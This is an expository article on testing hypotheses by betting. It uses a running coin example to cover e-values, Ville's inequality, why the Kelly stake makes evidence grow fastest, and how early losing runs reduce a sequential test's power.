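# Kelly betting in sequential tests: growth of evidence, losing runs and risk control

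## How a bet can test a hypothesis

A sequential test is a statistical test in which observations arrive one at a time and the investigator may decide after each one whether to stop. An investigator can run such a test by betting against the hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of real or play money and bets on each observation at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Nobody can expect to get rich at fair odds, so a bettor who does get rich has evidence that the hypothesis is wrong, and the evidence is stronger the richer the bettor gets. The Kelly bet, which John L. Kelly Jr. proposed in 1956, is the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, though a few early losses can leave the bettor with very little.

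### Ordinary tests and repeated looks

A test begins with a null hypothesis, or null, which is a claim about how the data arise. In this example, the null is that a coin is fair, so it lands heads with probability 0.5. The alternative is a different distribution for the same data, in this case that the coin lands heads with probability 0.75.

In an ordinary test, the investigator fixes the number of observations beforehand and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is in a set of outcomes that would be improbable if the null were true. The level, α, is the highest permitted probability of rejecting a true null, and is usually 0.05. The power is the probability of rejecting the null with the data available when the alternative is true. Suppose the test uses 20 tosses and rejects on 15 or more heads. A fair coin gives that many heads with probability 0.021, so the test satisfies a level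 of 0.05. Under the alternative, the probability is 0.62, which is the power.

All this holds for a single look at the data. Suppose an investigator tosses the coin five times and rejects the hypothesis that it is fair if she gets five heads. Otherwise, she tosses it three more times and rejects on seven or more heads out of eight. If she still hasn't rejected, she tosses it another three times and rejects on nine or more heads out of eleven. Each rule used alone has a false-rejection probability between 3.1% and 3.5%. When she uses them in turn, the total probability of a false rejection is 3.1% after the first look, 5.1% after the second and 6.3% after the third, because each look gives a fair coin another chance to seem biased.

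The problem is much worse when the number of looks is unlimited. Investigators often reject the null when the p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, is at most α. Ramdas and Wang (2025) point out in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, for typical tests, an investigator who keeps sampling until the p-value is at most α will eventually reject a true null with probability 1. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

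Researchers often check their results while still collecting data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a well-known 2010 study that reported benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking for the effect along the way. At the time, this had seemed like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. Nobody can enforce a ban on such checks, so it makes sense to want a test that stays valid when researchers make them.

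### The betting game

Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, considers someone who claims that a probability distribution P describes some outcome. He treats the claim as an offer to sell any payoff for its expected value under P. A sceptic picks a payoff that cannot be negative, pays the price, and collects the payoff once the outcome is known. If the bet multiplies her money by a large factor, that factor is evidence against P. She must declare the bet before the outcome is known and may never risk more than she has.

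Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides on a whim what to forecast each day, perhaps rainfall one day and temperature the next. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets each day at the forecaster's own probabilities, using only the money she has accumulated so far. If she has $1,000 after a year or two, that is evidence against the forecaster's probabilities, even though nobody planned the whole series at the start.

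An ordinary test at level α is also a bet, in which the bettor pays 1 for a ticket worth 1/α if the data fall in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. A bettor who loses has no stake left for the next round. Only a bettor who knew the result in advance could have chosen the ticket that pays 1/p when the p-value is p, so a p-value should not be read as a win of 1/p.

The example used from here on comes from *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (Cook and Flaherty, 2024). Before each toss, the bettor stakes half her current wealth on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 3/2, and tails multiplies it by 1/2. Under the null, heads has probability 0.5, so the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 3/2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 1 and the bet is fair. Under the alternative, heads has probability 0.75, and the expected multiplier is 0.75 × 3/2 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 1.25.

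The two multipliers are likelihood ratios, meaning the probability of the outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null: 0.75/0.5 = 3/2 for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 for tails. Shafer gives a short proof that every fair bet has this form. Let S(y) be the payoff of a one-unit bet when the outcome is y. Fairness means that the products S(y)P(y) add up to 1. None of them is negative, so they form a probability distribution; call it Q. Then S = Q/P. In the other direction, if Q is any distribution, the payoff Q/P has expected value 1 under P, because the sum of Q(y) over all outcomes is 1. So whoever places a fair bet has thereby named an alternative, knowingly or not. Staking a fifth of one's wealth on heads gives the multipliers 1.2 and 0.8, and these belong to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. (That half is the Kelly stake for a coin at 0.75 still needs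 an argument.)

After n tosses with h heads the bettor's wealth is (3/2)^h × (1/2)^(n−h). Here is one run of eight tosses:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | heads | heads | tails | heads | heads | heads | heads | heads |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 |

Ramdas and Wang use the same eight results to show how much a p-value depends on the experimenter's intentions. The p-value is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times and 0.078 if it was to toss until five heads came in a row. Someone who receives the data without the plan cannot tell which to report. The wealth is 8.54 under either plan.

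### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. It is the payoff of a one-unit bet that is fair or unfavourable to the bettor when the null is true. The multiplier from a single toss is an e-value, and so is the wealth after eight tosses, here 8.54.

A test martingale is a nonnegative wealth process that starts at 1 and in which, under the null, expected wealth after the next round equals present wealth, given everything seen so far. The coin bettor's wealth is a test martingale because each multiplier has expected value 1 under the null, whatever the earlier tosses were.

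Many nulls contain more than one distribution. One example is the claim that the coin lands heads with probability at most 0.5. If the true probability is p, the expected multiplier is 0.5 + p, so for p below 0.5 the bets are unfavourable and wealth tends to shrink, which does no harm to the test. For some very broad nulls, though, no single wealth process that is fair or unfavourable under every member can grow. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of exchangeability, the claim that the order of the observations carries no information. The solution is to play many games in parallel, each against a different part of the null, and report the smallest wealth among them. This gives an e-process, which is a nonnegative process that, under each distribution in the null, stays below some fair or unfavourable wealth process starting at 1. Equivalently, its value is an e-value whenever the investigator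 chooses to stop. Every test martingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test martingales.

### Ville's inequality

The test rejects the null at level α once wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 justifies this threshold. Under the null, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The proof takes a few lines. Let the bettor play under the null with one change: the first time her wealth reaches 1/α, she stops betting and keeps the money. Each round is now either a fair bet or no bet, so her expected wealth after n rounds is still 1. Her wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if she has stopped by round n. Therefore

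1 ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α by round n),

and the probability on the right is at most α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the event that wealth reaches 1/α at any time at all. If some bets are unfavourable, expected wealth is at most 1 and the argument goes through unchanged. An e-process lies below such a wealth process, so it crosses the threshold no more often.

The rule against staking more than one has is essential. A gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after every loss will eventually come out ahead with probability 1, even at fair odds. The rule defeats this scheme because a long enough losing run leaves the gambler unable to cover the next stake.

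In the running coin example, the true probability of a false rejection is somewhat below 0.05. The bettor's wealth is under 20 just before crossing, and one head multiplies it by 3/2, so she crosses with less than 30. If she never crosses, her wealth shrinks towards zero, because a head and a tail together multiply it by 3/4. Her expected wealth of 1 must therefore come entirely from the runs that cross, each worth between 20 and 30, so the probability of crossing is between 1/30 and 1/20. Ramdas and colleagues describe such overshoot as a second-order effect in practice, but with stakes as large as half the bettor's wealth, it can lower the probability of a false rejection by up to a third from the nominal level.

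### Stopping and continuing

Ville's inequality covers every round at once, so it holds under any stopping rule. The investigator may look at the results after each toss and stop because the money has run out or the result already looks good, or continue because the result is close to looking good. The probability under the null that she stops with a wealth of 20 or more is still at most 0.05. If wealth passes 20 and later falls back, the rejection stands, because the inequality applies to the highest wealth ever reached.

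A different team can also continue the test. Suppose the first laboratory stops after the eight tosses above with a wealth of 8.54, short of the 20 needed to reject the null. A second laboratory hears of the result, tosses the coin eight more times and gets six heads and two tails, which multiplies the wealth by 2.85. The combined wealth is 24.3, so the null is rejected. Ramdas and Wang prove that this is valid for e-processes in general: the second bettor may use the first result to decide whether and how to bet. P-values are hard to combine in this way because the second study's existence depended on the first study's result. The guarantee holds only if all the data are counted. If someone drops the first few tails or reports only the best of several batches, betting gives no more protection than any other method.

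The freedom to stop at any time means that the bettor needs stronger evidence to reject. Seven heads in eight tosses would suffice for an ordinary test with eight tosses fixed in advance, but she would need three more heads in a row to get past 20. However, she can often finish sooner than a fixed-sample test would. Ramdas and Wang compare the two approaches on a harder problem, distinguishing a fair coin from one with heads probability 0.6. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to keep both kinds of error at 5%. They also simulated a sequential test that rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 and stops without rejecting when it falls to 0.05. When the alternative was true, this test took 139 tosses on average and had a power of 0.96.

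### Observations other than coin tosses

The game extends to any observation X between 0 and 1, such as a test score or the fraction of a crop that survives. Let the null be that X has mean m, given the earlier observations. The bettor chooses a number λ before seeing X, and her wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m).

Under the null, X − m has expected value 0, so the multiplier 1 + λ(X − m) has expected value 1. A positive λ is a bet that the mean is above m, a negative λ is a bet that it is below m, and λ = 0 is no bet. To keep wealth from going negative, λ must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. At either limit, the bettor can lose everything on one observation. For the coin, with heads as 1, tails as 0 and m = 0.5, the limits are −2 and 2, and λ = 1 gives the multipliers 3/2 and 1/2. If X is instead a score between 0 and 1, and the first three scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, then betting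 λ = 1 against a mean of 0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.4 × 0.9 × 1.2, or about 1.51.

The bettor may change λ each round based on what she has seen, as long as she fixes it before the next observation. Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, gives the example of a taster who must tell whether espresso was poured into milk or milk into espresso. The first bet, 20% of the wealth, loses and reduces it from 1 to 0.8. The second, 40% of the remaining wealth, wins and raises it to 1.12. These bets correspond to λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8 in the notation above.

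The formula assumes nothing about the distribution of X except its bounds and its mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that every test martingale for the null "the mean is m" has this form for some choice of the λs.

### Origins

In his 1939 thesis, Ville was attacking Richard von Mises's account of randomness, not thinking of statistical practice. He called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it shows that a gambler is unlikely to win a casino's entire capital. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with tests that follow a single stopping rule, set in advance to achieve chosen error rates. From the 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed procedures that stay valid at all times, including tests that can run until they reject, which they do with probability 1 when the alternative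 is true. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games in books published in 2001 and 2019, and Shafer's 2021 paper proposed the outcome of a bet as a simpler way than the p-value to report scientific evidence. Five researchers, including Shafer and Vovk, settled on the term "e-value" in a video call in 2020, after most of the theory had been developed.

Kelly approached the subject through gambling and information theory. His 1956 paper concerns a player who bets repeatedly at favourable odds and must decide how much of her wealth to risk on each bet. Ramdas notes that Kelly's game is a test of a fair coin against a biased one.

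## Why the Kelly bet makes evidence grow fastest

So far the coin bettor has staked half her wealth on every toss, but any fraction between 0 and 1 is a fair bet under the null and gives a valid test. If the alternative is true, the fraction she stakes determines how quickly the evidence grows, or whether it grows at all.

### The trouble with expected wealth

Suppose heads has probability q and the bettor stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads at even odds. The toss multiplies her expected wealth by

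q(1 + f) + (1 − q)(1 − f) = 1 + f(2q − 1).

When q is above 0.5, this rises in a straight line with f, so expected wealth is largest when she stakes everything on every toss (f = 1). With q = 0.75, expected wealth grows by half with each toss and reaches 3,325 after 20 tosses. But a single tail takes all her money. The probability of 20 tosses without a tail is 0.3%, and the entire average comes from that case, in which she holds 2^20, a little over a million.

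Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, remarked that the high average would be "little comfort" to a gambler who goes broke with probability one if the game continues indefinitely. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, opens with the same warning. In a test, the all-in bettor passes the threshold of 20 only if the first five tosses are all heads, which happens with probability 0.24 under the alternative. In every other run her wealth falls to zero, and no further data can raise it.

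### Deriving the Kelly bet

Wealth is a product of multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) After n tosses with h heads,

log wealth = h log(1 + f) + (n − h) log(1 − f).

Divide by n. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads h/n settles down to q, so log wealth per toss settles down to

g(f) = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f).

This is the growth rate. It is the slope of the line that log wealth follows in the long run, and it is also the expected increase of log wealth from one toss. To find the best stake, set the derivative to zero:

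q/(1 + f) = (1 − q)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2q − 1.

The function g is concave, so this is its maximum. A bettor who thinks the coin is fair stakes nothing, one who is certain of heads stakes everything, and the stake rises linearly with q in between. For q = 0.75 the stake is 1/2, as in the running example. The growth rate is then 0.75 × log(3/2) + 0.25 × log(1/2) = 0.131 per toss, so wealth typically grows by about 14% per toss. At this rate, log wealth takes about 23 tosses to rise from 0 to log 20 ≈ 3.00.

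| Stake | Expected multiplier | Growth rate per toss | Tosses to reach 20 at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.095 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.131 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.038 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | −0.094 | wealth shrinks |
| 1 | 1.5 | −∞ | wealth falls to 0 |

In the table, the expected multiplier rises with the stake, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of one half and turns negative above about 0.84. A bettor who always stakes 0.9 therefore loses nearly everything in the long run, even though she has the right alternative and every bet is favourable.

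### Growth rate as information

For bets with more than two outcomes, the quickest route is through the fair payoffs of the previous section. Every fair one-unit bet against a null P has a payoff of the form S = R/P for some distribution R. Suppose the data really come from Q, and let S* = Q/P. For any other fair payoff S, the expected value of the ratio S/S* under Q is

Σ Q(y) × S(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y) S(y) = 1.

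If Q rules out some outcomes that P allows, the sum may fall below 1, which strengthens the argument. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of log(S/S*) is at most log 1 = 0. Therefore no fair bet has a higher expected log payoff than S*, and the Kelly bet is the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null.

Its growth rate is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y)/P(y)),

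the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it measures how fast data from Q discredit P. For the running example it is the 0.131 found above. A coin with heads probability 0.6 has a divergence from a fair coin of only 0.020.

Kelly's interest in this quantity came from communication engineering. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire while bookmakers still offer even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his capital each time. If each message is right with probability q, he should stake a fraction 2q − 1 of his capital, which then grows at exactly the rate, in bits, at which the noisy wire transmits information. For q = 0.75 the rate is 0.189 bits per game, or 0.131 in natural logarithms. Claude Shannon's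 coding theorems had given the transmission rate its meaning, and Kelly showed that the same rate arises without any coding.

Kelly also noticed that the gambler can achieve the best bet by dividing all his money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, three quarters on heads and one quarter on tails in the running example. Heads then returns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and tails 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same multipliers as before. If the bookmaker takes no cut, this division is best whatever odds he posts. In a test, the odds come from the null, and the division of money depends only on the alternative.

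### Why slower bettors fall behind without limit

A rival who always stakes some other fraction f has a growth rate g(f) below the Kelly bettor's rate g*. The log of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's, divided by the number of tosses n, tends to g* − g(f). Because this limit is positive, the ratio grows exponentially and eventually stays above any bound. If the rival stakes a quarter of their wealth each time, the difference in growth rates is 0.035 per toss. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the Kelly bettor is 34 times as rich as the rival.

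Kelly proved essentially this, but he acknowledged that his argument covers only rivals who divide their money the same way every time. It doesn't cover a rival who stakes more after a win or looks for streaks.

In each round, whatever the rival has seen and however she bets, the ratio of her multiplier to the Kelly multiplier has expected value at most 1 under the alternative. The ratio of her wealth to the Kelly bettor's, S/S*, therefore behaves under the alternative as a bettor's wealth does under the null, where the game is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that she ever becomes c times as rich as the Kelly bettor is at most 1/c. In particular, after n tosses she is ahead by a factor of n² or more with probability at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one, she has such a lead only finitely often.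 A lead smaller than n² adds at most 2 log(n)/n to her growth rate, which vanishes as n grows. So no rival can sustain a higher growth rate than g*, and if hers is lower by any fixed amount, the ratio of her wealth to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero.

Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved a much more general version. Maximising the expected log return of each round, given everything known so far, is optimal for an investor in the long run, however the returns behave or depend on one another.

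A rival can still end up ahead of the Kelly bettor. Suppose she stakes everything on the first toss and then copies the Kelly bettor. If she survives, her wealth grows at the same rate as the Kelly bettor's. The first toss is heads with probability 0.75, which puts her ahead by a factor of 4/3 permanently, and with probability 0.25 she goes broke. The expected ratio of her wealth to the Kelly bettor's is therefore 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

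### From growth to testing time

An investigator usually cares less about wealth than about how many observations it takes to reject. Let τ be the number of tosses until wealth first reaches 1/α. Wald's identity says that for a sum of independent steps with the same mean, the expected total at a stopping time is the mean step times the expected number of steps, provided that number is finite. The expected log wealth at τ is therefore g × E[τ]. It must be at least log(1/α), so

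E[τ] ≥ log(1/α)/g.

In the running example, the lower bound on the expected time to reject is 22.9 tosses. The last head takes log wealth past the threshold by less than log(3/2), or 0.405, which adds at most 3.1 tosses, so the expected time is between 22.9 and 26.0 tosses. This 3.1-toss difference is the same at every level α, so it matters less as the level becomes stricter. Each tenfold reduction of α adds 17.6 tosses to both bounds.

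Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, establish such bounds for a broad class of games. In each round the bettor divides her wealth between two e-values, and the observations are independent with a common distribution. Tests for the mean of a bounded variable are of this kind. For the coin, the two e-values are a double-or-nothing ticket on heads and another on tails. Write g* for the best growth rate that any constant division achieves under the true distribution, and assume that it is positive. They prove two things:

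- Every betting strategy in the class, including those that change the bets in the light of past data, has E[τ] ≥ log(1/α)/g*.
- As α tends to 0, the ratio of E[τ] to log(1/α) tends to exactly 1/g* for suitable strategies.

The lower bound holds at every α and follows from the argument about rivals. When a rival's wealth reaches 1/α, her expected log wealth is at most g* × E[τ], the expected log wealth of a Kelly bettor who has watched the same data.

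The matching limit requires two more conditions. First, the change in log wealth per round under the best constant division must have a finite moment of some order above 2, which excludes extremely erratic bets. Second, the strategy's log wealth must trail that of the best constant division chosen in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than n. A strategy can meet this second condition without using knowledge of the alternative. For a bettor who knows the alternative and keeps to the Kelly bet, the moment condition is enough. That condition always holds in the coin example because the multiplier takes only two values, both nonzero.

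Breiman had already shown that the difference between the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a target and a rival's grows without bound as the target moves further away. Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the expected times by log(1/α), which shows by what factor the rival is slower. A bettor who stakes a quarter of their wealth needs about 1.37 times as many tosses as the Kelly bettor, which is an extra 8 at level 0.05 and an extra 20 at level 0.001.

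For a single null distribution P against a single alternative Q, the lower bound log(1/α)/KL(Q‖P) applies to every sequential test, so the Kelly bettor cannot do much better by switching to another kind of test. The bound also roughly shows how hard a problem is. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulate a test of whether a mean is at most 0.3 when the data are coin tosses with heads probability 0.4. The best growth rate is 0.023, so at level 0.01 the bound is about 200 observations. When the null mean is at most 0.4 and the true probability is 0.9, the rate is 0.55 and the bound is about 8. For a coin with heads probability 0.6 tested against a fair one, the bound at level 0.05 is 149 tosses, close to the average of 139 that Ramdas and Wang found in a simulation where the test could also stop early without rejecting.

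### Nulls with more than one distribution

A composite null contains several distributions, and an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of them. The formula Q/P cannot be applied directly, because there is no single P to put in it. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) proved in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* that a log-optimal e-value still exists for any null and any single alternative Q.

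They call it the numeraire, the finance term for an asset used as the unit for pricing everything else. If X* is the numeraire and X is any other e-value, the expected value of X/X* under Q is at most 1. Jensen's inequality then makes X* log-optimal, as it did for S*. Conversely, if X* is log-optimal, the mixture (1 − t)X* + tX is also an e-value for small t > 0, so its expected log under Q cannot be higher than that of X*. Letting t shrink to zero gives the condition on X/X*. The numeraire is unique, except on outcomes to which Q gives probability zero. It is a kind of likelihood ratio, Q/P*, where P* belongs to an enlarged null. This enlarged null contains all distributions under which every e-value for the original null has expected value at most 1, each of which may have total probability less than 1.

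Enlarging the null sometimes leaves the best bet unchanged. If the null says that the coin lands heads with probability at most 0.5, the numeraire against 0.75 is still the bet that was best against the fair coin alone, with multipliers 3/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. This is because the bet remains an e-value for the larger null, and adding distributions to a null can rule out competing e-values but cannot add any.

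Playing the numeraire again in every round can fail completely as a way to test a composite null. *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a simple example, in which the null says that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails and the alternative is a fair coin. The null allows either result on a single toss, so a bettor who considers one toss at a time never finds a bet worth making, even though two tosses that differ would refute the null.

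Their other coin example makes it possible to measure the loss. The null now says that the heads probability is either 1/4 or 3/4, the same for all tosses, and the alternative is again a fair coin. Let a one-toss e-value pay a on heads and b on tails. It must satisfy

a/4 + 3b/4 ≤ 1 and 3a/4 + b/4 ≤ 1.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 2, which implies ab ≤ 1. The growth rate under a fair coin is half of log(ab), so it cannot be positive, and the numeraire for one toss is to make no bet. Over two tosses, however, the results differ with probability 3/8 under either null coin and 1/2 under the fair one. A bet that pays 4/3 if they differ and 4/5 if they agree is fair under both null coins, since 3/8 × 4/3 + 5/8 × 4/5 = 1. Under the fair coin it grows at 0.016 per toss. The best bet grows at 0.033 per toss on blocks of four tosses and 0.050 on blocks of eight. As the blocks get longer, the rate approaches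 0.144, the divergence of the fair coin from either null coin.

Ram and Ramdas prove that this holds generally. The best long-run growth rate against any null is the limit, as n grows, of the best expected log payoff on n observations, divided by n. Bets on long enough blocks of observations come arbitrarily close to this rate. In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf describe a scheme in which the bettor plays the numeraire on a block of one observation, then on a block of the next two, then on a block of the next four, and so on.

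A bettor who bets on blocks cannot stop in the middle of one and claim the wealth she had at its start. Suppose she bets everything on the next toss of a fair coin, as part of a block of two. If she could see the toss, stop with her old wealth of 1 when she loses, and otherwise wait to collect 2, her expected wealth would be 1.5 under the null. The safe rule is to count her wealth as zero in the middle of a block.

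Ram and Ramdas show that the best rate can't exceed the smallest divergence of Q from any distribution in the null, but can be smaller. The two are equal under a mild condition that covers every finite null, though the literature has often treated them as equal in general. In one of their counterexamples, the alternative Q is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The null contains a sequence of near-copies of Q, each of which gives almost no probability to a short stretch next to 0, and the stretches get shorter along the sequence. Every one of these distributions has a divergence above 0.5, because an observation in its stretch would be very strong evidence against it. But for any number of observations, the null contains distributions whose stretch is so short that the data will almost certainly miss it. No bettor can make wealth grow at a positive rate against such a null,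 and no test can reject it with probability 1 when the alternative is true while keeping its level.

### Is log wealth just one taste among many?

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives the value a person puts on each amount of money. Maximising expected log wealth looks like the choice of someone whose utility is the logarithm, and people with other utility functions may prefer a different bet. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the usual defences of the Kelly bet from this angle. One defence it rejects is that over enough bets the Kelly bettor also has the highest average wealth. This is false here, because after n tosses the Kelly bettor's expected wealth is 1.25^n and the all-in bettor's is 1.5^n.

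In Kelly's account, the logarithm comes in because wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so log wealth adds up and the law of large numbers applies to it. The logarithm has nothing to do with the value the gambler attaches to money. If the winnings did not multiply, there would be no reason to use it. Kelly's example is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who bets differently.

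The results about rival bets and expected rejection time answer the objection for a test that can go on indefinitely, because they don't depend on utility. An investigator who wants to reject a false null at a strict significance level, after as few observations as possible on average, has a reason to use the Kelly bet whatever she thinks about money.

The objection still applies to a test that has to end. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. In the running example, the Kelly bettor cannot reject with only five tosses, since five heads bring her only to 7.6, whereas the all-in bettor rejects with probability 0.24.

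In *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, Koning (2026) has the investigator choose a utility function for e-values that reflects what they want from the evidence, then maximise its expected value under the alternative. With log utility, a rejection at level 0.01 is worth twice as much as one at level 0.1, because 100 is the square of 10. The other classical choice is the smaller of the e-value and 1/α, which gives no extra value to evidence beyond the threshold. Maximising the expected value of this utility gives the most powerful test in Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's standard theory of fixed-sample tests.

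A family of utilities with two parameters connects them. For an e-value x and a number h of at most 1, the utility is (x^h − 1)/h, which becomes log x as h tends to 0. A cap at 1/α removes any value from evidence beyond that point. For a single null distribution and h below 1, the best e-value is

(c × Q/P)^(1/(1 − h)), or 1/α if that is smaller,

where the constant c normally makes its expected value under the null equal to 1. With h = 0 and no cap, this is the likelihood ratio, and so the Kelly bet. For a single toss of the running coin without a cap, h = −1 gives a stake of 0.27, h = 0 gives 0.5 and h = 1/2 gives 0.8. As h approaches 1, the stake approaches the bettor's whole wealth. With h = 1 and a cap at 1/α, the result is the Neyman-Pearson test.

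For example, in a batch of 20 tosses at level 0.05, the Neyman-Pearson e-value is 20 for 15 or more heads, 15.9 for exactly 14, and 0 for fewer. After 15 heads the Kelly bettor has 13.7, so she doesn't reach the 20 needed to reject, but the Neyman-Pearson bettor does. She has 369 after 18 heads, when the Neyman-Pearson bettor still has 20, and 0.51 after 12 heads, when the Neyman-Pearson bettor has nothing.

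Koning regards log utility as an elegant default but objects to treating it as right for every problem. If an investigator needs evidence of at least 1/α from one batch of data, the capped utility suits her better, while the logarithm is attractive when independent data keep arriving. Koning also doubts that most practitioners hold the Neyman-Pearson utility, since they would usually prefer a rejection at 1% to one at 5%, at least slightly. A poor choice of utility reduces power or speed, but the result is still an e-value and the false-rejection guarantee holds. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the Kelly bettor has half her starting wealth, and she can continue the test if more tosses are possible.

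## What an early losing run does to a test

The Kelly bettor has an advantage on average and in the long run. But a test usually has a limited number of observations, and the first few may go against the bettor even when she is right. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and the bettor knows this and stakes half her wealth on every toss.

### Three tails at the start

Suppose the first three tosses are tails. This happens with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or 1.6%, and leaves her with 1/8 of her starting wealth. Five heads in a row would not quite restore her starting wealth.

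To reject the null she must reach 20, so she now has to multiply her wealth by 160. Cook and Flaherty point out that this is the same as starting again with a wealth of 1 and a level of 0.00625, because 1/0.00625 = 160. At a growth rate of 0.131 per toss, the expected further wait is at least log(160)/0.131 = 38.8 tosses, compared with 22.9 at the start. Each opening tail adds 5.3 tosses to the expected wait, on top of the toss itself.

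The damage is worse when the number of tosses is limited. Suppose she can make at most 20 tosses. Her wealth reaches 20 with 8 heads and no tails, 10 heads and one tail, 11 and two, 13 and three, or 15 and four. With five tails she would need 16 heads, which would take 21 tosses. The probabilities of all the sequences that reach one of these points add up to a power of 0.53, the same figure that Cook and Flaherty found in 10,000 simulated runs. After three opening tails, she can succeed in only two ways. She can throw 13 heads in a row, with probability 0.024, or 15 heads with a single tail somewhere before the thirteenth, with probability 0.043, so her power falls to 0.07.

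| Opening tails | Probability | Wealth | Gain needed | Expected further wait (at least) | Power with 20 tosses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 20 | 22.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 40 | 28.2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 80 | 33.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 160 | 38.8 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/16 | 320 | 44.1 | 0.01 |

After three tails, she would need 35 more tosses, or 38 in all, to get back to a power of 0.53. She is not allowed to discard the three tosses and restart with a wealth of 1, because if she did so every time her wealth fell to 1/8, she would be certain to reject a true null eventually.

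### Statistical bankruptcy

Cook and Flaherty call this statistical bankruptcy. The investigator has so little wealth left that the remaining observations are unlikely to bring it to the threshold. Whether a given wealth is too low depends on how many observations remain. A wealth of 1/8 is close to hopeless with 17 tosses left, but with 35 left the bettor is more likely than not to reject.

Her wealth never reaches zero, because each tail takes half of whatever she has. Thorp (2006) notes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that this requires capital that a player can divide without limit. A casino with a minimum bet can ruin a player, though the chance is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting capital. A test played with imaginary money has no minimum bet.

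A bettor can still hold wealth after rejection has become impossible. In the 20-toss test, this happens at the fifth tail if the test has not yet rejected, and the bettor may then hold anything from 1/32 to 9.1. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) describes how to turn a test designed for a fixed sample size into a wealth process that leaves nothing unused in this way. The wealth is the probability under the null, given the data so far, that the test will reject, divided by α. It becomes exactly zero when rejection becomes impossible, which in the paper's example of a fifty-patient trial that needs 20 good outcomes would be at the thirty-first bad one. The Kelly bettor's leftover wealth is useful only if the test is extended beyond 20 tosses.

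In their simulations, Cook and Flaherty count a 20-toss test as ruined if its wealth never reaches 20 and ends below 0.25. Ruin requires 11 heads or fewer, which has a probability of 4%. The worst 1% of the tests that failed to reject had an average final wealth of 0.043.

### How long losing runs get

Three tails in a row are rare at the very start of a test but common somewhere in it. A run of at least k tails begins at the first toss or just after a head, so the expected number of such runs in n tosses is about 0.75n × (1/4)^k. This drops to one when k = log₄(0.75n), and the longest run should be about that long. A more exact calculation for large n gives

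expected longest run ≈ log₄(0.75n) − 0.08,

apart from a tiny fluctuation that arises because run lengths are whole numbers. The expected longest run is about 1.9 tails in 20 tosses, 3.0 in 100 and 4.7 in 1,000. Quadrupling the number of tosses adds one tail. In 20 tosses, the probability of at least one run of three or more is 20%.

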